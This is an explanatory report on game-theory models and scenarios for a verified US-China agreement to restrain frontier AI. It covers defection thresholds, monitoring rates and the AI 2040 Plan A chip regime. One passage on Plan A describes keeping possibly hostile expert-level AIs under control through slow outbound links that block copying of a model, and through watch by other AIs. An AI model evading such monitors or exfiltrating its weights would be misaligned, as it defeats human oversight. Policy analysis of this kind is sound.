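| Value of winning | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | never defects |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | never defects |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 20% |

Verification lowers *P*(*W* | *D*), the defector's chance of winning. If inspectors caught every violation immediately, neither state would have a head start, and the defector would win about half the time. Fast detection can therefore protect an agreement only if the threshold is above 50%. Below that, each state would prefer an open race to the agreement, and better inspection cannot help. The parties would need a punishment worse than a race, or a more valuable agreement.

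The 0.74 threshold can be expressed in terms of *p*, the probability of detection in time from the first section's calculation. Suppose a cheater who is caught in time faces an even race and one who isn't is certain to win. Then the cheater's chance of winning, *P*(*W* | *D*), is 1 − *p*/2, and keeping it below 0.74 requires *p* to be at least 52%. That is close to the one-half required in the earlier example, where the only response to cheating was also to start racing.

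When the risk of catastrophe is high enough, a state has no reason to defect even if it is certain to win. By the inequality, this happens when *P*(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/*U*(*W*). Aarne and Petrie's text mistakenly gives the threshold as 1/*U*(*W*). The two formulas agree when *U*(*W*) is 2, but when *U*(*W*) is 10, the printed threshold is 10% and the correct one is 90%.

#### What the chips would change

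Chips that only report their activity would not prevent a violation, but the other side would learn of it quickly, which would keep *P*(*W* | *D*) close to one half. Each party would still own a large stock of unrestricted computing power, and if the agreement collapsed, both could use it for forbidden work almost immediately. Aarne and Petrie expect such a race to be unusually dangerous, but in their model this danger makes the agreement more stable, because a higher *P*(doom) makes defection less attractive.

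Chips that block forbidden computations would prevent ordinary cheating. But a state that bypassed the block would be racing against a rival whose chips were still restricted, so *P*(*W* | *D*) could be higher than with reporting alone. The size of the increase would depend on how the state bypassed the block. Opening and tampering with chips one by one is slow, but a software flaw might unlock a whole fleet of chips at once, and fear of that could deter states from signing.

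Neither type of chip provides information about computing done elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie's scheme therefore also needs a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, along with intelligence agencies to look for stockpiles of unprotected hardware.

#### Joining in the first place

The model can also describe the decision to sign, except that one state may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might sign under plausible values. In their own example it would not, because racing would bring it 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than the agreement would. The leader would sign only if *P*(doom) were above 17%, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader.

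The laggard should be much easier to satisfy. With a 20% chance of winning, it can expect only 0.27 from a race, so in theory it should accept a very unequal deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. China could rationally refuse an unequal deal if it put its chances of winning above 20%, or if it thought permanent second place little better than losing. The model assumes an agreement worth 1 to each side, so it leaves out bargaining over how to divide the benefits, which may be the hardest part of the negotiation.

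#### Limits of the model

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that they simplify heavily by assuming that a state either complies or defects, and that any detected defection ends the agreement. Real violations would range from turning away an inspector to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. Governments might repair the damage after a small violation; for example, the cheater could accept more intrusive inspections for a while. But discovering one secret site would still leave everyone wondering whether there were others.

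They also admit that governments would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI, although the model scores both at 0. Scoring conquest higher makes cheating more tempting. If it were worth 0.3, the threshold in their example would drop from 74% to 68%.

Once *P*(doom) is high enough, nothing in the model induces a state to defect. Aarne and Petrie call this "obviously unrealistic", because a state with a commanding lead could use some of it to slow down and work on safety. With *U*(*W*) at 1.5 and a 35% risk of catastrophe, a state certain to win the race has an expected payoff of 0.975 from defecting, so it keeps the agreement. If its lead allowed it to cut the risk to 20%, the expected payoff would rise to 1.2 and it would defect. A government might well believe it could do this even if it couldn't, so a widely shared fear of AI protects an agreement less than the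 formula implies.

### The dispute over the payoffs

The American law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

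The first claim holds in RAND's model only if *c* is larger than *G*. In the numerical example, the cost of acceleration would have to rise from 10 to more than 20. Restraint also becomes stable with *c* still at 10 if *G* shrinks enough, which requires the gap between winning and losing to narrow from 80 to less than 40, or a lone accelerator's chance of winning to fall from 75% to less than 62.5%. Verification could lower that chance, and so change the payoffs themselves, because a cheater caught early gains less of a lead.

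Even with *c* at 30, a state does better by racing if it thinks its rival is probably racing, so that belief has to change too. Martin and Kelly's conclusion about rational choice therefore depends on their claim about verification, because the payoffs in this example would still lead to a race if audits could not make each side at least two-thirds sure that the other is not racing. Audits of known developers would supply only part of that assurance, because a state would presumably not volunteer a covert project for audit.

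Restraint could be rational whatever the rival did, but only under a different assumption about the danger. RAND's model applies the full harm as soon as one country accelerates. Suppose instead that the harm is 30 when one accelerates and 60 when both do. A country whose rival is racing now gets 10 by holding back and 0 by joining in, so it holds back, and verification is no longer needed. If the two harms are 10 and 40, the game becomes chicken, in which each country wants to race if it expects the other to yield. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that one racer causes the full harm among those that later work could relax. Two hurried programmes might well be more dangerous than one, unless the first AGI decided the outcome and the loser's never mattered.

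A model that includes the option to stop appears in an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability *q* that it loses control and everyone suffers doom. Otherwise it wins an amount *W* at the other's expense. Building while the rival pauses is a mistake if the expected harm outweighs the expected prize, which happens when

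*q* > *W* / (*W* + the harm from doom).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that an agreement could not work unless the probability of doom was well above 50%. By this formula, 50% is the right threshold only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

The essay presents it as encouraging that two heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have put the risk at 10% or more. But a state just past the threshold must be very sure that its rival has paused before pausing is the better choice. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, the state must be at least 81% sure at a 12% risk and 44% sure at a 20% risk. The essay correctly says that the fear of losing cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but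 that fear can still wreck an agreement. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 71%.

It is also unclear whose values belong in the formula. One reader of the essay pointed out that an individual leader might expect superintelligence to let them live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age, which would make winning far more valuable. The beliefs of company executives are also weak evidence about governments. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay in a newsletter from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, makes a more cautious case than Martin and Kelly do. It argues that a pause can serve a state's own interest under specific conditions, and treats whether those conditions exist today as a separate question.

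An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view, that Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region" where both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side getting it first even more. It argues that since both would share the risk of extinction and only the winner would get the prize, "the rational move is to ignore the risk". That doesn't follow in either race model. A state suffers its own losses in full even if its rival suffers too, so it should weigh those losses against the prize. It can ignore the danger only if it expects the rival to race anyway and thinks its own acceleration adds nothing to the risk. The suicide region is real, but it is the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, and a state could leave it if it had good reason to think the other would too.

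Other models reach pessimistic conclusions by changing what the players can do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. A treaty that capped chips without restricting sabotage would not address that incentive.

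A close race may make an agreement easier to sign but harder to keep. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the two countries are, because cooperation could help both obtain transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. Aarne and Petrie's calculation supports this for signing, since a state with an even chance of winning gives up less than one with an 80% chance. However, when two countries are level, a small secret advance could decide the outcome, which in RAND's terms means a low *x* and a large *G*. A country that was years behind would gain little from the same amount of cheating.

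All of these arguments are weaker if the two governments disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides see the same risks and rewards. If Washington instead puts the cost of acceleration at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30, with everything else as in the numerical example, Washington accelerates in a one-off game whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but it can predict that Washington will accelerate. It then gets 30 by accelerating too and 10 by holding back, so it accelerates. Inspectors could not reassure Beijing, because its suspicion would be correct. For both sides to hold back, Washington would have to see acceleration as more dangerous, or face retaliation soon enough to make accelerating unprofitable.

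## A model in which growing compute shortens an agreement's life

In RAND's repeated game, the threat of retaliation protects an agreement only if the rival notices cheating within one round, and a round has no fixed length. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) measures the time to detection in months. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The later a country cheats, the more chips it has to cheat with and the less time its rival has to respond. In the main example, the countries plan to pause for 36 months, but the agreement leaves both better off only through month 18.9.

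### How a follower catches a paused leader

The model has a leader, a follower and a capability index that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI automates machine-learning engineering, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader going at full speed needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. That figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote the Plan A scenario. The group puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, and Finke cites an estimate of about seven. The group nevertheless thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models (training on their outputs) and using algorithms discovered in America.

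Gan takes a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, and explains the difference by splitting the follower's progress into two parts. The follower's own research adds an amount *a* to its capability each month. Diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader, closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts when the gap is *g*, and *a* stays constant, the follower draws level after

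(1 / *δ*) × ln(1 + *δg* / *a*) months.

The ratio *δg* / *a* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. For a six-month lead to take 12 months to close, the ratio has to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start.

Suppose the gap is 100 units. The follower begins by closing 16.7 units a month, 13.3 through diffusion and 3.4 through its own research. At that pace it would catch up in six months. But it has less to copy as the gap narrows, so after six months it is still 31 units behind and closing only 7.5 a month. By the time it catches up, its pace has fallen to the 3.4 units a month that come from its own research.

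The full version of the model lets the follower's research speed up as its compute grows and its own models improve. When this version is fitted to the same lead and catch-up time, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share; it follows from the AI Futures Project's two judgements about China. It is also sensitive to those judgements. In the constant-speed version, the share would be 58% if the lead were eight months instead of six.

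### The price of deterrence and the price of consent

During the pause, both countries stop trying to make their systems more capable but continue their safety research. Before it begins, the leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the countries race. If it accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret.

In Gan's model, each country receives *C* if both show restraint, *T* if it breaks out successfully, *R* if they race, and *S* if it waits while the other side advances. The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with *T* highest, then *C*, *R* and *S*.

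Monitoring turns up evidence of cheating at an average rate of *m* findings per month. If the victim has a response window of *w* months, the chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−*mw*). A cheater that escapes detection gets *T*. If a finding does arrive in time, the victim restarts its own programme and both countries get *R*. Cheating therefore has an expected payoff of

e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R*.

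The cost of monitoring drops out of the comparison, since a country has paid it whether it cheats or not. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when the expression above is no larger than *C*, and rearranging gives a minimum level of monitoring:

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*.

There is also a maximum. If each unit of monitoring costs a country *η*, the country joins only when *C* − *ηm* is at least *R*, the value of racing without an agreement. So *m* cannot exceed (*C* − *R*) / *η*. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum:

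ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*.

Both countries have to pass this test. When their payoffs and costs are the same, the one with the shorter window decides the matter.

The example calculates the payoffs from simpler values. A country values survival at 1 and sole control over what follows at 4, and under mutual restraint or in a race it expects half of that control. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. The same arithmetic gives 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other country advances.

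With those values, ln(2.2 / 1.5) is 0.383. At a monitoring cost of 27, each country will pay for at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, findings per month, which is one finding for every 18 months of continuous cheating. The window must therefore be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, a minimum that Gan calls the critical window.

### Why a 32% chance of detection is enough

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has 12 months to respond. Deterrence then requires 0.383 / 12, or 0.0319, findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would need 31 months on average to find a covert project and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within those 12 months.

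A 32% chance of failure is enough to deter cheating because a cheater has more to lose than to gain. Compared with keeping the agreement, a successful breakout gains 0.7 and a failed one loses 1.5. A 68% chance of gaining 0.7 and a 32% chance of losing 1.5 cancel out almost exactly. The earlier illustrative game required a 50% chance of failure because its gain and loss were equal.

The calculation describes the cheater's incentive but does little for the victim's safety. If a government cheats anyway, because it misjudges the situation or values control more than its rival supposed, it succeeds 68% of the time. To hold that figure to 10%, its rival would need 0.192 findings per month, more than three times what either country will pay for. Even if both spent everything that cooperation is worth to them, a breakout on the first day would have a 51% chance of success, so a defence ministry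 would be unlikely to describe the agreement as verified.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A pause keeps the follower's models where they are but does not stop this growth. If the follower starts cheating at month 12, it has twice the research capacity it had at the beginning. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61, rather than to six, because diffusion is no faster than before.

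| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. Racing becomes the better option at month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months. Throughout this period, the capability gap between the two countries' models stays the same as on the first day.

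A fixed deadline for detecting violations can fail for the same reason. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to detect any violation within a year, which is just fast enough at the start. If the follower begins cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

### What moves the date

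The next table varies one assumption at a time and gives the last month in which the agreement still leaves both countries better off.

| Change to the example | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
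| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, up from 13% | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |
| Leader expects 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% of control after a race | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

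The cost of monitoring has the largest effect. Doubling it raises the critical window to 13.8 months, which exceeds the actual window even on the first day. Halving it lowers the critical window to 3.45 months, and the agreement then lasts until month 31.8. After that, the leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up.

Each month the leader spends restarting shortens the window by a month and the agreement by about four months. Cheaper monitoring compensates for some delay in restarting. If monitoring costs half as much, a leader that needs two months to restart can still keep the agreement going until month 25.4.

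A follower with more compute depends less on copying, so it slows down less as it nears the leader. With as much compute as the leader and no help from diffusion, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries could never reach an agreement at the baseline cost, but at half that cost they could, at least for a while.

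If the two countries are level, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so the window as defined so far is zero. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. Suppose a decisive lead is the progress a country makes in the first 12 months at full speed. A year into the pause, research capacity has doubled, and a covert project makes the same progress in 7.02 months. With this threshold, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but it never starts if a six-month lead is decisive.

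If the leader gets a larger share of control, the follower becomes the party more likely to break the agreement. With 45% of control instead of half, the follower values mutual restraint at 2.32 and a race at 0.88, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. Cheating becomes more tempting, and the follower has slightly less reason to pay for monitoring. If the follower instead expects 55% of control, the agreement lasts longer, until month 25.7.

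Matched safety research is the only change in the table that negotiators could write directly into the agreement. The follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation, matched research reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%. Applied to the example's 10% risk, that reduction raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if the extra checks raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

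### Checking the inputs against data

The six-month doubling time is somewhat questionable. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan bases it on growth since the early 2010s in the compute used to train machine-learning models, which is different from a country's total stock of chips. According to the *AI chips* pages of the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. Refitting the follower's equation to a nine-month doubling time moves the last supportable month from 18.9 to about 27.

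Data on chip ownership have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so China has roughly a seventh of the American amount. In the main example, the follower does as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. If Chinese developers got as much research out of each chip as American ones, and devoted the same share of their chips to research, their own research would run at about 37% of the American speed. That change alone would bring the date forward to about month 4. With the slower growth of compute as well, the date would be about month 8.

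These adjustments are rough and leave out the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent chips. Even so, the main example's assumption of such a weak follower looks generous.

### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

The example's 40% risk of catastrophe in a race is lower than the risk in the scenario that the rest of the model is based on. In that scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% risk with one country and 80% with two. A completed 36-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 2.3%.

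A greater chance of doom makes cheating less attractive, as in Aarne and Petrie's model, but here it also weakens the leader's threat to restart development, which holds the agreement together. A leader that discovers cheating restarts only if the control it would recover is worth the extra cost and danger. In the example, the recovered control is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and danger 0.8, so the leader restarts. If a race carries an 80% risk, the recovered control is worth only 0.4, less than the 0.6 in extra development costs alone, so the leader would rather let the follower win. The follower knows this and would not be deterred even if inspectors caught it every time.

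Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes credible. Meanwhile, growing compute limits how long the agreement can last. With the scenario's own risks and the baseline monitoring cost, Gan finds that cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The two governments would need something other than deterrence to sustain the pause for the first six months.

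Lower risks do not save the agreement either. If development at full speed carries a 25% risk, the leader is willing to restart from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the countries stop paying for monitoring at month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 5.3. The 18.9 months in the main example therefore depend on the risk being high enough to make a pause valuable, but not so high that no country would consider racing.

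The 2.3% figure also depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach the top of the index ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its AI defensively. If the other country's programme instead remains dangerous until it too reaches the top, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% risk of catastrophe rather than 7%.

### How much the result owes to its assumptions

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the payoffs assigned to survival and control, and the result is sensitive to them. The following table changes only one number from the main example, the value of sole control, which was originally 4.

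| Value of sole control | Critical window (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | None | Holding back is best whatever the rival does |
| Between 2 and 2.67 | None | Cheating pays, and the victim would not restart |
| 3 | 4.6 | Supportable until about month 30 |
| 4 | 6.9 | Supportable until month 18.9 |
| 8 | 8.9 | Supportable until about month 11 |
| 16 | 7.4 | Supportable until about month 17 |

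A government that places little value on control needs no monitoring. One that values it slightly more is in a game of chicken, where no amount of monitoring deters violations. As the value of control rises from 3 to 8, the agreement ends sooner. At 16 it ends later again, because the benefits of avoiding a race have grown relative to the fixed cost of inspections. An observer who knew the value of control only to within a factor of two could not tell whether the agreement would last one year or two.

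The monitoring cost of 27 is also a chosen number, and no estimate connects it to a budget for inspectors or a quantity of equipment. It covers only resources. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a state, and Gan acknowledges that the game leaves out this danger.

The model assumes that every finding is true and made public. It leaves out inspectors who mistake a commercial data centre for a covert project and intelligence agencies that withhold findings to protect a source. False alarms would be damaging because countries respond to a finding by restarting development. If two countries each had one false alarm every five years on average, the first would be expected within 30 months, before a 36-month pause was due to end. An accused government could also dispute uncertain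 findings, and a month spent arguing has the same effect as a month spent restarting.

The model fixes the response window for a breakout by the leader at 12 months, although the leader's compute grows as well. If the window shrinks in the same way, and a lead equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the leader becomes the harder country to deter and the last supportable month falls to 12.4. The original date holds only if a decisive lead takes at least 15.5 months of full-speed progress.

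Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that being overtaken means losing. The follower in the model passes a leader that has paused. Once ahead, the follower has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan works through a case in which the follower cheats from the first day and the leader suspects nothing for the full 36 months. The follower moves ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the index first, in month 39.6. If the goal is to reach the top first, this follower's breakout fails even though nobody detected it. The model therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it for a crippling cyberattack before the leader recovered.

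The model leaves out some factors that would favour cooperation. For example, it covers a single review date, whereas governments that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating. However, mutual racing remains a stable outcome at every date, as in the simpler games.

### What would stop the clock

A compute registry appears nowhere in the model, which represents verification only by the rate of findings and their cost. The equation for a cheating follower nevertheless shows where limits on chips would matter. If the follower starts cheating *d* months into the pause, its speed *v* months later is

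*a* × e^(*γ*(*d* + *v*)) × *φ* + *δ* × (remaining gap),

where *γ* is the growth rate of its research capacity and *φ* is the help it gets from its own AI models. The starting date *d* enters only through the growth term. If *γ* is zero, that term equals 1 at every date, and the follower takes equally long to catch up whether it cheats in the first month or the thirtieth. Gan's proof that the window eventually shrinks to nothing, labelled Corollary 1, accordingly requires *γ* to be greater than zero.

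With the paper's other parameters unchanged, freezing the follower's capacity from the first day would hold its catch-up time at about 15 months. This is longer than the original 12 because the follower would also gain no capacity while catching up. A freeze that began after a year would hold the catch-up time at about 10.4 months. Even halving the growth rate would keep it above the critical 6.89 months until about month 42, after the 36-month pause has ended. A real agreement would have to restrict the leader's capacity too, since the leader's window for cheating can shrink in the same way.

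Registering chips does not slow the growth of the follower's research capacity, because a fully registered stock can keep doubling. A cap on chips slows it only partly, because better algorithms would still let each chip do more. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. If that gain continued during a pause and worked like extra compute, the follower's research capacity would still grow by a factor of √3, or 1.73, each year, compared with 2 in the main example. Freezing the number of chips would then cut the exponential growth rate by only about a fifth. The threefold gain describes an industry free to do research, so a treaty that also restricted research on algorithms might slow growth more if inspectors could enforce it.

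Inspections could also help by limiting how much compute a cheater can use. In Gan's model, the follower secretly runs its entire normal programme, with all the chips it would have used openly. Suppose inspectors can account for declared compute well enough to confine a covert project to a hidden stock one-tenth the size. The project's own research would then run at 32% of the speed, and it would need 3.3 doublings of compute, or about 20 months, to make up the difference. That delay would move the last supportable date past the end of the pause. This benefit does not depend on a higher rate of findings, so a model that included a registry might give considerably more optimistic results.

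Plan A relies on a version of this argument. According to a reply in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the scenario deliberately lets compute grow while heavily limiting progress in algorithms, because algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. If hidden compute stocks do not grow along with declared ones, *γ* is close to zero for a covert project whatever happens to the national total.

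A government could still use its declared chips to cheat openly, and the AI Futures Project itself calls such a stock of unused compute "dry tinder". A pause can also free more of the growing stock for safety research. Gan calculates in the companion paper that a developer starting a year late could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

Another LessWrong post, *AI breakout time* (2026), proposes that negotiators agree on the response window itself. The idea comes from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The proposed limits would keep any cheater at least two to three years away from dangerous AI. The margin is wide because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, and according to the post, aiming for three years and getting one is better than aiming for one year and getting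 four months. Negotiators could reach a given target in different ways, for example by permitting a more capable model and halving the number of chips that anyone may hold. If an illicit improvement in algorithms leaked, the overseeing authority could order the destruction of the most capable permitted models to restore the margin.

In the main example, the two countries start with a window of 12 months, so a two-year minimum would require much tighter limits from the first day. Someone both governments trusted would also have to re-estimate the window at every review.

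## AI 2040: Plan A, a written scenario of a US-China agreement

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes an agreement that the United States and China make in 2029 and keep for eleven years. By comparison, a pause in Gan's main example stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. The proposal behind the scenario, Plan A, would let AI advance slowly under joint supervision and delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, describe the plan as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors.

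The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation. The group doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but they intend the consequences in the story as predictions of what would happen if governments did. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policy proposals look less workable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

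### The agreement year by year

The scenario begins with AI companies on course to reach superintelligence in 2030. A series of alarming advances convinces the US government that it cannot control the situation while racing China, so it proposes joint regulation, and China agrees. As a crude first step, both countries declare their chips, and nobody trains new models for about six months in 2029, although existing ones keep running. Inspectors can enforce a halt like this through declarations and site visits, without access to anyone's algorithms.

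Meanwhile, the two governments take control of the supply of new chips. They tell the few companies that design or make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, calls this part easy. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, so his assessment is not independent. The summary also says little about Taiwan, which needed a special arrangement in the MIRI draft.

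Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and investigators should be able to trace many of the others through Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records. The owners then move their chips into licensed data centres, which "AI 2040: Plan A" calls whitesites, where the other country's auditors install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop, so a deal signed in a hurry would have to rely on simpler checks at first.

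Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, and people everywhere can use them. Under a rule called total research transparency, the companies must publish their AI research. This is meant to stop a company from hiding a dangerous breakthrough, or a government from secretly training a model to be loyal to it. Model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, stay secret.

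Around 2035, the two countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities, holding it at roughly the level of the greatest human experts. "AI 2040: Plan A" argues that people could control such systems even if the systems had hostile aims. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Huge numbers of these systems then work on how to make a superintelligence safe. By 2040 they have succeeded, governments give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and capabilities start rising again. Alexander says the scenario restarts progress this soon only to keep the story moving, and that the AIs should have until 2100 if they need it.

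The agreement starts with chips but later has to cover economic growth too, because AI makes economies grow so fast that a difference in growth rates becomes a military threat. If the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the US economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's within ten years. The parties therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor.

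A simpler alternative is an indefinite halt, which AI 2040 calls Plan S. Its authors take the idea seriously, and Kokotajlo has said that it might even be better. Their main worry is that a halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another race, with little to show for the delay. Alexander cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons as a precedent. They lasted for decades before the last of them expired in 2026. Plan A tries to finish the safety research before the agreement fails. That makes sense if more capable AI helps a great deal with the research and people can control it in the meantime. Someone who doubts either point, or who expects a halt to last, has reason to prefer Plan S.

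### Why the two governments sign

AI 2040: Plan A assumes that the US government makes good decisions throughout. It aims to portray other countries realistically, which includes having them work against the United States when that serves their interests.

Plan A therefore has to explain why China would accept. It argues that China would share American fears of social disruption and of losing control of AI, and would also be losing the race. It predicts that in 2029 the United States will have better models than China and much more compute, which would widen the American lead over time, so an enforced tie would be a gain for China. This fits Aarne and Petrie's model, in which the laggard should accept even a very unequal deal. Plan A also meets Salib's objection that China will not accept permanent second place, because Chinese companies catch up in the scenario.

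American consent is harder to explain. In the same model, a country that is well ahead may prefer to race, and Plan A would also require the United States to give up its lead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario avoids the real bargaining problem. Beijing would be attracted by access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

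"AI 2040: Plan A" makes its best case by arguing that the American lead is worth less than Washington thinks. It says the winner of a race probably wouldn't be far enough ahead to slow down and make its systems safe, and people probably wouldn't keep control of superintelligent systems built in a hurry. This is slightly at odds with its account of China, which depends on a large American lead. Both claims can be true if the lead is large enough to frighten China but too small to protect the United States. An American president would have to believe both, and would probably hear the opposite from the leading AI companies, which the scenario predicts would strongly oppose the plan.

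One author, asked how the necessary change in the US government would come about, favoured pitching the plan to the Trump administration and any later one. Political will should grow as AI affects more of ordinary life, but by then it might be too late. The scenario starts the deal one year before AI can take over coding, and an earlier start would be safer because a covert project would start with less capable AI. Alexander adds that big political changes happen in crises, when governments turn to whatever plan is available. This is a good reason to write a plan, but it doesn't make this one more acceptable to either country.

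Friedman reports that the authors put the chance of governments adopting Plan A at only 3% to 15%, and the chance that an agreement would fail within ten years at about 48%. If the risk of failure is the same every year, it is about 6.3% a year, and an agreement signed in 2029 has a 49% chance of surviving until 2040. Multiplying that by the chance of adoption gives a 1.5% to 7% chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it until 2040. Given the 48% estimate, Plan A is also not obviously much more durable than the halt it rejects. The authors' case for Plan A rests on how much safety research the parties could finish before a collapse.

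### How many chips could stay hidden

According to Alexander, *AI 2040: Plan A* estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The supplement gives this range with 80% confidence. The 1.5% of chips left unlocated would be close to the pessimistic end of the range.

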